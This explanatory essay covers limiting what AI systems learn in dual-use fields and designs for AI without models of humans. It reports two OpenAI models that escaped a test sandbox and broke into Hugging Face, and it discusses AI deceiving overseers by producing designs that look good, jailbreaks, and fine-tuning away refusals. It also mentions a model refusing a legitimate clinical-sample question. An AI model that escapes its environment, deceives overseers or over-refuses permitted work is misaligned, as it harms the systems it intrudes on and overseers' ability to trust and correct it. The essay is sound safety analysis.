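# Limiting what an AI system may learn: mathematics and other dual-use fields

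## What does it mean to limit what an AI system learns?

AI developers sometimes limit what their systems learn about a field or do with that knowledge. A company may delete virology papers from a language model's training text, alter the trained model so that it no longer shows that knowledge, train it to decline certain questions, or tell its own staff not to use it on certain problems. The usual reason is that the field is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Virology is the standard example, because designing vaccines and building a biological weapon require much of the same science. Codebreaking is another example, and it became urgent in 2026, when researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

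These measures act on different things and fail in different ways, although people tend to describe them all as limiting what a model "knows". To understand the differences, one has to start with how a model acquires knowledge.

### How knowledge gets into a model

A language model consists mostly of weights, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets these weights. The model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a huge corpus of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right continuation a little more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad survey of research on general-purpose AI, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

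A language model picks up facts from its training text rather than having them entered one at a time. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) studied this process in OLMo-7B, a small and now old model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The researchers inserted chosen facts into the training text and measured, step by step, how probable the model made them. Each encounter raised the probability, which fell again once the fact stopped appearing, so lasting knowledge came from many small gains that accumulated faster than the model forgot. The gains were largest for recall of the text itself, smaller for the same fact in other words, and smallest for questions that required combining it with something else. If larger models behave the same way, they will still learn a fact that recurs on thousands of web pages after many of those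 pages are removed.

Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller set of examples. A medical firm might use radiological images, while a company preparing a chatbot uses examples of good answers and polite refusals. The examples can also come from another model. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who tuned highly capable models this way on as few as 1,000 examples. A student whose own corpus contained no virology could in principle learn some from a teacher whose corpus did.

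A model can also learn from problems without seeing any solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, each attempt is scored, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. In mathematics and programming, an ordinary program can score the attempts by checking whether the answer matches or the code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, recommends such checkable rewards wherever a task allows them, because they require almost no computation, always give the same answer the same score, and leave fewer loopholes than a second model that imitates human judgement. The method suits mathematics unusually well but is a poor fit for much of virology, where checking an answer requires a laboratory experiment.

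Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities it did not already have from pretraining. Some argue that it can only draw out latent ability, since a model that never produces a correct solution never earns a reward to learn from. Others point to tests that allow a model many attempts at each problem. After the training, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises substantially, which should not happen if the training only made existing successes more frequent. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reviews the debate and concludes in favour of new abilities, arguing that a model can master the small steps of a problem separately and then combine them into solutions it could not reach before. Developers could limit a model's abilities by controlling its pretraining corpus if reinforcement learning only draws out what the model learned there,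 but if it builds new skills, the model could become competent in a field that its developer had carefully excluded from the corpus.

A model also receives material while it runs, such as a document a user pastes in, a page a search tool fetches, or a few worked examples in the prompt. Models can pick up a new task from such examples alone (in-context learning), without any change to their weights. So a model with no virology in its weights can still read a virology paper, and a developer who has filtered the training data still has to decide what the search tool may open.

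### What it is for a model to "know" virology

A model described as knowing virology may be able to state facts, such as which receptor a given virus binds to, or carry out tasks, such as working out why a laboratory protocol failed. Knowing the facts does not guarantee that a model can troubleshoot, because troubleshooting draws on practical know-how that people usually acquire at the bench. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of the specialists at troubleshooting. It is uncertain how far such a score translates into real weapons, since a weapon also requires equipment, controlled materials and a series of difficult physical steps.

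Limiting what a model learns is different from limiting what it will answer. A model trained to refuse a question may still have the answer in its weights. In *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) distinguish between suppressing a capability and removing it, and they think that many existing methods only suppress. They also admit that the difference is hard to test. An evaluator who fails to get a dangerous answer out of a model has shown only that certain attempts did not work, and the model may still have the capability.

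A model may also be able to reconstruct a dangerous technique from ordinary biology and chemistry, even after a developer has removed every passage on the technique from its training data. Siddiqui and colleagues give this as a reason why nobody can offer absolute guarantees. The problem is greater for mathematics than for virology, because deriving new results from old ones is most of what mathematicians do.

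### Where a limit can fall

A developer can intervene in the training data, the weights that store the knowledge, the answers the model gives (and to whom), and the problems people give it. Virology provides examples of all four.

Data filtering means removing material on a field from the training corpus before the model sees it. The clearest examples in virology come from models that read biological sequences instead of English. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus), and the model then did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. ESM3, a model of proteins, did worse on virus benchmarks after a similar omission. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) takes these results as a reason to control the most worrying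 new data before AI developers can get it. It proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 holds the vast majority of biological data and carries no restriction. Level 1 covers the sequences and protein structures of eukaryote-infecting viruses, and the levels rise to level 4, which covers data on what makes a potential pandemic virus more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than its known natural forms. The proposal assumes that a model's abilities stay close to the data it trained on. The paper acknowledges that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the upper levels restrict, and that the levels would need redrawing if this proved general.

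Some of the same researchers also showed that an ability removed by filtering can be restored. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from human-infecting viruses, and it got better at predicting held-out sequences from such viruses and at predicting which variants of SARS-CoV-2 escape immunity. The training data or computation needed for such a repair is the restriction's recovery cost. The researchers compared the repaired model with the filtered one, so the result does not show how close it came to a model that had been trained on viruses all along. Still, a restriction is much weaker if an outsider can undo it with a public database and a little computing time than if undoing it takes as many resources as pretraining did.

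Alternatively, the developer can train the model on everything and then use unlearning, which adjusts the model's weights so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. The developer must define a restricted field, which the model should lose, and a retained field, which it should keep. In virology, the restricted field might be methods for making a human pathogen more lethal, and the retained field the rest of biology, including everything that vaccine work needs. The developer collects examples of each and adjusts the weights until performance drops on the restricted examples and holds on the others. As Siddiqui and colleagues explain, a filter has to catch almost every relevant document, whereas unlearning can start from a small sample, provided that the sample is accurate. However, unlearning often leaves traces, and several groups have seen supposedly erased knowledge re-emerge. Both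 methods are also complicated by entanglement, the degree to which restricted knowledge depends on, or follows from, knowledge that the developer keeps.

Limiting a model's answers leaves its knowledge intact. Major developers train their models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, and several also use separate filters to screen questions and replies. Developers can also set different limits for different users. Google DeepMind lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, its tool for designing proteins. Arrangements like this, which give vetted users abilities that the developer refuses to the public, are called trusted access.

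The remaining option is to limit the problems people give the system. In virology, the nearest practice comes from safety testing. Researchers who want to measure how much a model helps with weapons work often use harmless stand-ins, such as culturing low-risk bacteria or synthesising a pharmaceutical, because the real task might break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, and the results could be dangerous to share. They choose not to pose the real task, even though the model might well be able to help with it. Codebreaking offers a more direct example. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, which relays a report by The Information, OpenAI's chief research officer told staff to stop putting cryptography questions to its models, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. Such a rule is useful where the model's work would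 create dangerous new knowledge, but it would achieve little against a technique already published in journals.

### Three layers of capability control

Siddiqui and colleagues sort the methods into three layers that follow a model's life cycle. The data layer covers every choice about training material, in pretraining or later, including filtering, hand-picking or artificially generating a corpus. The learning layer covers changes to the model's weights or internal activity, including unlearning and training the model to refuse. The system layer covers the controls around the finished model: standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, monitors that read the model's written reasoning, and rules about which information may reach which tools.

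The scheme's layers match the four places closely but not exactly. Limits on training data correspond to the data layer, and limits on stored knowledge fall within the learning layer. Limits on answers can belong to either the learning layer or the system layer. The difference matters in practice because a trained refusal is copied with the model's weights, while an external filter stays on the company's servers. Limits on the problems people set have no layer of their own. A set of problems for reinforcement learning counts as training data, but the scheme doesn't cover an order to researchers not to ask a finished model about a certain cipher, because the order binds people and the scheme deals only with the model and the software around it.

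The scheme is part of an argument for treating capability control separately from alignment, the effort to make a model act on human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context. A question about a pathogen may be proper in a classroom and criminal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. Capability control, as Siddiqui and colleagues use the term, sets limits that hold in every context, such as a limit on detailed guidance for making a human pathogen more lethal. One objection is that knowledge in a large model is so diffuse and interconnected that nobody can remove a dangerous part without damaging general reasoning. They accept that removal is difficult and aim more modestly to make the capability harder to extract. That looks like a more useful standard than removal because it allows for degrees. But a difficulty that stops one adversary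 may be trivial for another, so it matters which danger the developer has in mind.

### The dangers that limits address

The most familiar danger is misuse by users. Limits on answers help a fair amount against someone who reaches a model only through a company's website, because that person can do little besides type questions, and the company can close accounts and repair a filter when it finds a flaw. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who got past filters by claiming a legitimate scientific purpose, asking about lesser-known chemical weapons, or using different terms.

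Retraining is a harder problem. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model. They can leave out the external filters and fine-tune away the refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Theft would put a closed model in the same position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but it also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers. Once others have the weights, protection depends on how little of the restricted field the model contains and how hard the rest is to recover. For this reason, Siddiqui and colleagues regard control of the training data as the most robust defence for open-weight models.

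The remaining danger is that a model itself acts harmfully, without any malicious human involved. Conger's *Autonomous Threat* describes how two OpenAI models, during a test of their hacking ability in July 2026, got out of their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, to look for clues to passing the test. Training the models to refuse malicious users would not have helped, because no user had asked for the break-in. Keeping them from learning to hack would have helped, in the sense that a model cannot use a skill it lacks, but hacking was the skill being tested, and it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. One of the two models was unreleased, so any limit meant to address this danger has to cover models that customers never use. OpenAI and Anthropic say that the safeguards they are adding against new attacks on widely used encryption apply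 to their internal models as well as their commercial ones.

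## Why keep a dangerous field out of a model?

The main argument for keeping a field of knowledge out of a model concerns misuse. It runs as follows:

1. Some knowledge substantially raises the chance that an attacker who has it will cause mass harm.
2. Training a model to refuse questions about that knowledge leaves the knowledge in its weights.
3. Refusals sometimes fail, and anyone who has the weights can train them away.
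4. A model without the knowledge cannot supply it, however an attacker asks.
5. So a model that lacks the knowledge is safer than one that refuses to share it.

Few people dispute the second and third steps, though the fourth needs some qualification. Most disagreement is about the first step, because it assumes that a lack of knowledge is what stops attackers now.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives the reasoning behind that assumption. Most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the few who do rarely have the biological expertise and resources to build a weapon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will give expertise to people who already have the motive. On this view, a model could increase the danger without changing what anyone wants, because more people would have both the motive and the skill.

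### Refusing and not knowing

An attacker who can only type questions to a model needs a jailbreak, a wording that gets past its refusals. An open-weight model can be attacked without one, because retraining can remove the refusals. This can happen by accident when someone retrains the model for an unrelated purpose, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, which describes experiments with such models.

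There is some evidence that refusals also do little to stop ordinary users. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biological experience access to several leading models of 2025 and set them hard questions related to biosecurity. Of the participants with model access, 89.6 per cent gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some of these participants may never have met a refusal, and some of the questions came from general science tests that there is little reason to block.

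Even a refusal that almost always works can fail if people test it often enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a refusal fails once in 10,000 tries and that the tries are independent. The chance that it holds on any one try is 0.9999, and the chance that it holds on all of 50,000 tries is 0.9999 raised to the power 50,000. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000 ≈ 0.993,

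or about 99.3 per cent, and the average number of failures is five. To bring the chance of any failure down to 1 per cent over the same number of tries, the developer would need a refusal that fails only about once in five million.

Independence means that the outcome of one try has no bearing on another, which is not true of real attempts. If thousands of people paste in the same unsuccessful prompt, the later tries add little to the first, so the true chance of a failure is lower than the formula gives. The developer may also close the account of someone who keeps trying. But a persistent attacker changes the wording after each refusal, and once a wording works, other people can copy it. The 99.3 per cent is therefore not an estimate for any actual model, but it does show that the failure rate per try is a poor guide to safety unless one knows how many tries there will be.

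Absence of knowledge does not erode in this way. When a refusal fails, the model can give a good answer because the knowledge was in its weights all along. When the knowledge is missing, 50,000 tries produce 50,000 guesses. A few may be right, but a novice cannot tell which, and in virology the way to find out is to run the experiment. (This protection is weaker in a field like programming, where an attacker can test a guess in seconds.)

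A model can still acquire the missing knowledge from the prompt, through retraining, or by deriving it from what it does know. EleutherAI tested the first route. When the prompt contained the relevant scientific abstract, a model with almost none of the restricted knowledge could answer questions on the restricted topic nearly as well as an unfiltered model. The first two routes at least require the attacker to find the right material, so they are easier for people who already know something about the field.

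### Which fields to keep out

Proposals for restriction mostly concern biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks. Companies usually group the first three with radiological weapons under the abbreviation CBRN. Biology gets most of the attention. In the CBRN section of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the threat models focus on biological risks, and the tests cover topics such as acquiring a bioweapon, troubleshooting in virology and evading the checks DNA suppliers run on orders.

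Amodei considers biological weapons the greatest concern because of their destructive potential and the difficulty of defending against them, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which relays reporting by the New York Times. Those two reasons cannot settle the matter alone, since they apply equally well to nuclear weapons. It also matters what prevents attacks at present and who else uses the knowledge. A reader can therefore put four questions to any proposed field:

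1. How much harm could one successful attack do, and would the harm spread by itself?
2. Is expertise what attackers lack, or do they lack something that a model cannot supply?
3. Could defenders fix the weakness or protect the victims in time?
4. How much legitimate work depends on the same knowledge?

The case for keeping a field out of a model is strongest where the harm is severe, expertise is scarce, defences are weak and legitimate use is limited.

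Methods for making a pathogen more transmissible do badly on all four questions. A virus reproduces, vaccines take time to develop and distribute, and few researchers ever need to do this work. Seth Donoughe, a scientist at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, says in TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* that a major reason past bioweapons attempts failed was that the attackers could not get the right expertise. But the answer to the fourth question changes quickly as the boundary widens, because biology as a whole has enormous legitimate use. A badly placed boundary obstructs that use. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a question about preparing clinical samples that Claude Opus 5.5 refused and several open-weight models answered.

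The case for keeping chemical weapons knowledge out of a model is somewhat weaker. Making and handling a nerve agent takes expertise, but the agent does not reproduce, so the harm stays near the place of release. The pesticide and pharmaceutical industries also use much of the underlying chemistry.

The main obstacle for a terrorist group seeking a nuclear weapon is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which a model cannot provide. Keeping weapon design out of a model therefore probably prevents few attacks, but it also has little downside, because hardly anyone outside government has a legitimate use for that knowledge.

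Cyberattacks differ from the earlier cases. Skilled attackers are scarce and the damage can be great, but defenders use the same skills to find flaws, and can repair a flaw once they know of it. The answer to the fourth question is therefore a reason to prefer trusted access to removal. Anthropic takes roughly this approach with its newest model. According to its *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model with a different level of safeguards. Cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in methods of encryption and digital signature, raises the same difficulty, because defenders need to know which methods to replace.

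### Do models actually help?

o3 outperformed most specialists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of 322 troubleshooting questions. TIME reports that specialists averaged 22.1 per cent in their own areas, compared with 43.8 per cent for o3. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* puts more recent models at 55 to 61 per cent, about level with teams of top virologists.

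Novices can draw on some of this ability. Zhang and colleagues compared novices who had both models and the internet with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of questions and computer-based tasks. Their headline figure, that the models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7 per cent, more than the experts did. The study was fairly small, with 57 participants, and involved no laboratory work.

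The best evidence on laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in carrying the gene for a fluorescent protein. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations.

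The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling specified pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four people in the group with models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five in the group without (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce that difference. The group with models did better at growing cells, by 68.8 per cent to 55.3 per cent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. It also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models make success less likely, to 2.62.

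The trial surprised forecasters, who had expected success rates of 27 per cent with models and 12 per cent without. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". But so few people in either group finished the core tasks that, if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The tasks were also separate exercises, some simplified, and participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. So the trial doesn't show that even the successful participants could have carried out a whole project, with or without a model.

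METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, published an account by one of the people who ran the trial. The author thinks the trial should lower estimates of the risk from the models of that time, but notes that it covers only novices doing laboratory work, not teams of experts. The trial may also understate what a more practised user could achieve. For example, 40 per cent of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph of their work.

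A later analysis suggests that the models' mistakes contributed to the participants' failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, 27 used the wrong DNA fragments in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Only the other 29 were in a position to succeed, and 12 of them (41 per cent) did, which suggests that poor hands-on skill was a smaller obstacle than the headline result implied. However, those 29 may have been the more able participants anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues also say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, although nobody has yet reported a comparable laboratory trial with the newer models.

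The finding also bears on the fourth step of the misuse argument. In this task, the models of 2025 gave plausible advice that sent people in the wrong direction, which is much what one would hope for from an ignorant model. Zhang and colleagues similarly observe that misleading answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because an attacker who is refused knows to look elsewhere. If that is right, a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge and guesses may protect better than one that admits its ignorance. Designing for this would be uncomfortable, since an honest researcher would get the same wrong answers.

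Developers have become more worried in their own assessments since the trial. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people make known chemical or biological weapons. In its 2026 assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as having the capabilities relevant to making such weapons, but judges that it falls short of the threshold for novel ones. The company says this second judgement is much less clear than it was for earlier models, and thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It thinks a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, gives limited help.

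These claims are weaker evidence than a trial. A company that "treats" a model as dangerous is deciding to take precautions, which it can reasonably do before anyone has demonstrated the danger. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the assessment of Mythos 5.1, urges Anthropic to run more tests with human participants and to commission independent risk assessments. Still, the claims do not conflict with Hong and colleagues' result, because the claims concern later models and, in the most worrying case, attackers with money and staff.

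Sceptics also have an argument that does not depend on the model tested. Olvera notes in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a weapon requires many steps to succeed in sequence. With seven steps and a 50 per cent chance at each, the project succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, and help with a few steps leaves the odds very low. The arithmetic is right, but it can also support the other side. If a model raised three of the chances to 90 per cent, the overall chance would rise from about 0.8 per cent to about 4.6 per cent, nearly six times as high. Whether that matters depends on how many people try and how many would die if one succeeded. The arithmetic also suggests that a developer need not remove everything relevant to a weapon, because withholding help with one or two difficult steps lowers the overall chance of success.

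### The objection that the information is already public

A common objection is that a model only repeats what anyone can find. When biosecurity experts told the New York Times that chatbots had given them detailed advice on weapons, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist. They have a point about what is public, since journals publish protocols, databases hold the genetic sequences of viruses, and companies sell synthetic DNA. If an attacker can get all of this without a model, removing it from the model achieves little.

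The usual reply is that the hard part is assembling the information and working out why an experiment failed. Jasper Götting of SecureBio tells Transformer that there is a stark difference between typing a question and getting everything synthesised, and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". A web search helps even less with troubleshooting. The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test were meant to be ones a search could not answer, and some cover knowledge that experienced colleagues pass on by word of mouth.

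One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks gives some support to both sides. In a long exercise on designing a virus, participants in both groups received the key published paper, and there the models gave no advantage: the group without them scored 58 per cent and the group with them 53. The researchers suspect that supplying the paper removed the hard part, which was finding it. On that reading, public information was enough for a novice who had the right document, but getting to the right document was a large part of what the models were good for. (Some models refused parts of the exercise, and participants did not see all of the instructions, so the result is only suggestive.)

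The reply is weaker if "troubleshooting" means laboratory skill in general. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) separate routine skills, such as measuring liquids and keeping cultures sterile, from the expert judgement needed to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques without supervision in weeks but needs years to develop expert judgement. Hong and colleagues' results fit this distinction fairly well. More than half of the group without models learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. Most people in both groups failed the DNA assembly task, which required them to work out which fragments belonged together.

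Jia and colleagues believe that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic skills. If so, an attacker on that path needs little expert judgement from a model, and keeping such judgement out of the model would protect mainly against more ambitious projects.

The reply is also a problem for developers who want to remove knowledge by deleting documents. Lists of dangerous pathogens are easy to find and delete, but they are also the easiest material for an attacker to get elsewhere. The ability to apply scattered knowledge to a particular failed experiment is more useful to an attacker, and no single document contains it.

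A newer version of the objection compares a model with other models instead of with the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether novices planning how to reconstruct a virus got more help from Beam, the company's new model, than from Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. The comparison is reasonable, because leaving knowledge out of Beam would do little to stop an attacker who can download an equally helpful model. But if every developer compares its model only with the most capable one already available, each release can seem to make little difference even as the small increases add up to a large one.

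## Why propose an AI that learns mathematics but not people?

Limiting what a model knows could keep it from helping malicious people, and it could also make the model itself less dangerous. A system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend can do far more damage if it can mislead them, which takes some understanding of what they notice, believe and will approve. A system that knew a great deal of mathematics or physics but almost nothing about people, including its own overseers, would be less able to deceive them. This argument treats mathematics as harmless, an assumption that the codebreaking discoveries of 2026 have weakened.

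### When a system knows what looks good

Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) urged safety researchers to work more on AI systems without human models. Kumar worked at DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of AI safety. They use "human model" to mean any part of an AI system that learns to predict or imitate people, such as a component that predicts whether a person would approve of an outcome.

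The main example is an AI that designs a transit network for a new city. Its makers first test it on invented cities, where it produces sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments, and they must then decide whether to trust it with the real one. If the system has no model of humans, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system could not have aimed to make it look good. If it does have one, it may have learned to produce whatever people approve of. The makers would then be checking the design with the same human judgement that the system had learned to satisfy, so their check would not be independent. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that high marks reveal less about what the student knows.

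Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that half of a system's designs are good, that 90 per cent of the good ones look good to an examiner, and that only 5 per cent of the bad ones do. The probability that a good-looking design really is good is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

Now suppose the system understands its examiners well enough to make 60 per cent of its bad designs look good. The same calculation gives 0.60. The designs are no worse than before, but approval is much weaker evidence that a design is good.

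Kumar and Garrabrant admit that a system without human models still has this problem. People who dislike a design will adjust the system and try again until they get one they like, which also selects for designs that look good. They think this pressure is weaker because it acts only when people intervene, not throughout the system's search.

Their other main worry is programming mistakes. If a bug reversed a system's goal, a system built to solve puzzles would avoid solving them, while one with a detailed representation of what people value might work towards the opposite of those values. They also think that a small design change could turn a system that predicts people well into one that manipulates them. They add two risks that are more speculative: a very detailed model of a person might itself be capable of suffering, and modelling people who pursue goals might produce a component that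 pursues goals of its own, though they think human models raise this second risk only slightly.

In a later conversation with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, Garrabrant revised the point about closeness and put most weight on what an overseer can see. He thought that with decades of work, people might learn to tell from a system's internals whether it is thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system that is thinking about people means to help them or manipulate them. If he is right, keeping knowledge of people out of a system makes oversight simpler, because any thought about people would be a warning sign.

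Shah was more optimistic about oversight, and his disagreement points to a drawback of the proposal. Overseers who correct how a system reasons also teach it about themselves, so a developer who wants the system to know nothing about people must give up some supervision that might have caught a bad goal early.

### STEM AI, domaining and the provability oracle

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a design called STEM AI, after the abbreviation for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would train a model only on abstract problems in these fields. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check that it never reasons about anything else. The design is meant to reduce the danger of deception. Such a model could still be very valuable, since predicting how proteins fold or designing nanotechnology requires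 little knowledge of people.

A STEM AI that thinks only about permitted problems could, in solving them, build a second model that thinks about other things. STEM AI also could not help align later systems with human values, because its safety depends on not thinking about people. It might therefore speed up the development of technology, including more powerful AI, without making that AI safer.

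Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has suggested keeping subjects apart inside one system. He wrote the idea into a work of fiction, as part of a list of principles for a limited AI that a more advanced civilisation might have to build in a hurry. In *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* he explains that the list is for a machine that carries out a single task without destroying the world. (Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.)

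His principle of "domaining" appears with the others in a repost, *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. Under it, the machine should learn only what its task requires and think about different subjects separately. While working out how to build a tool that moves molecules, for instance, it should not draw on what it knows about its operators. Domaining is less strict than STEM AI because the machine may know something about people. It rules out plans that combine subjects, such as a design chosen partly for how the engineers will react to it. The machine would remain useful for any task that divides into separate subjects.

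Two other principles on the list address the same question. "Behaviorism" forbids any detailed, accurate models of other minds. Under "Whitelisting", designers specify what is allowed instead of what is forbidden, so they don't have to foresee every dangerous topic. None of these principles comes with a method for making a neural network comply.

The provability oracle is the most restricted design. Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* reaches it through a dialogue in which Alice proposes tighter and tighter restrictions on an AI and Bob finds gaps in them. She first proposes sealing it in a chamber on the Moon with only a radio link, and he replies that it could manipulate whoever listens. She proposes not telling it about humans, and he replies that it might deduce a lot from its own code. She then proposes limiting its answers to a few bits and asking it which of two policies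 is better for the world. Bob objects that an untrustworthy system could use even that answer to steer events.

Alice's last version asks only for proofs. It relies on Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a short list of axioms that, usually with one addition, serves as the standard foundation of mathematics. A formal proof is a sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. The oracle would work like this:

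1. People choose a theorem and write it in formal language.
2. The AI searches for a proof and passes any attempt to a separate program.
3. The program checks each step and that the last line is the chosen theorem.
4. It outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise.
5. Thermite destroys the checker, and people see only the 1 or the 0.

The checker does not need to be intelligent, since it only compares each line with the rules. Nobody has to trust the AI either, because if the checker has no bugs and the axioms are consistent, the AI cannot get a 1 for a false statement. A 0 is less informative, because the AI may have failed to find a proof or may have withheld one. The AI can influence the result only by choosing whether to submit a proof it has found.

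Unlike STEM AI, the oracle limits the AI's answers rather than its knowledge, so the AI could know a great deal about people and have almost no way to use what it knows.

Bob accepts that the complete system might work, but calls it useless. It could settle whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has a proof. But he says most of the work in MIRI's field is deciding which theorems to prove, so such an oracle might advance some areas of mathematics by decades and his field by perhaps a month. Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems as well. Bob replies that it could then influence the design of future AI systems, which is the kind of power the restrictions were meant to remove.

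His verdict seems too harsh for mathematics, where a reliable answer to a well-chosen question is worth having. It is more persuasive as a judgement on whether the oracle would protect anyone from less restricted AI systems, which is the standard Bob has in mind.

### How people get back in

Mathematical and scientific text comes from people, so a system that learns from it also learns something about them. A reader can learn from a journal article what its writers found surprising and which objections they expected. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that even an abstract puzzle carries information about its designer. The task of designing a transit network reveals more about people, since nobody can specify a good network without describing its passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than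 one trained on human text and video. By that standard, an ordinary language model is a bad starting point, because pretraining consists largely of predicting what people write.

A developer could avoid some of this by training on formal proofs and scoring them with a program. Shah thought that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, and less on the source of its feedback. Scoring only the results of physics work could reveal little about people. Scoring the reasoning as well might multiply that information tenfold, though he said he had made up the number. He thought the same feedback would add perhaps 1 per cent for a sales system, because sales already teaches it so much about people. If he is right, developers of most systems can only aim to reduce what the system knows about people, not eliminate it.

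An AI that knows little about people will also find it harder to do what they want, because instructions nearly always leave something out. A system told to minimise the average journey time might close every station that serves a small neighbourhood, and without some idea of what the city's residents care about, it would have no reason not to. Kumar and Garrabrant count this among the main difficulties of their own proposal. Humans, or other systems without human models, would have to turn each useful task into an exact specification that does not refer to people. Mathematics suits the proposal well because a theorem is already an exact specification, but most of what people want from AI is much harder to write down.

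The remaining objection is that a restricted system may be unable to compete. A company with an unrestricted system can sell it for management and customer service as well as science, and the restricted system may not be better even at science. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that imitating human thought might be the best way to get good performance. Shah expected it to be, at least for general reasoning. He granted that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, does valuable science without human models, but he would have bet against a general scientific reasoner trained that way, because learning to reason from scratch is much harder than learning it from people.

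Competition also affects safety directly, because a restricted system can protect people from a rival's unrestricted one only if it is useful enough to replace the rival system or defend against it. Shah's own, more modest preference was to push AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. This limits which problems people give the model, without restricting what it knows.

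### Experiments on text about AI

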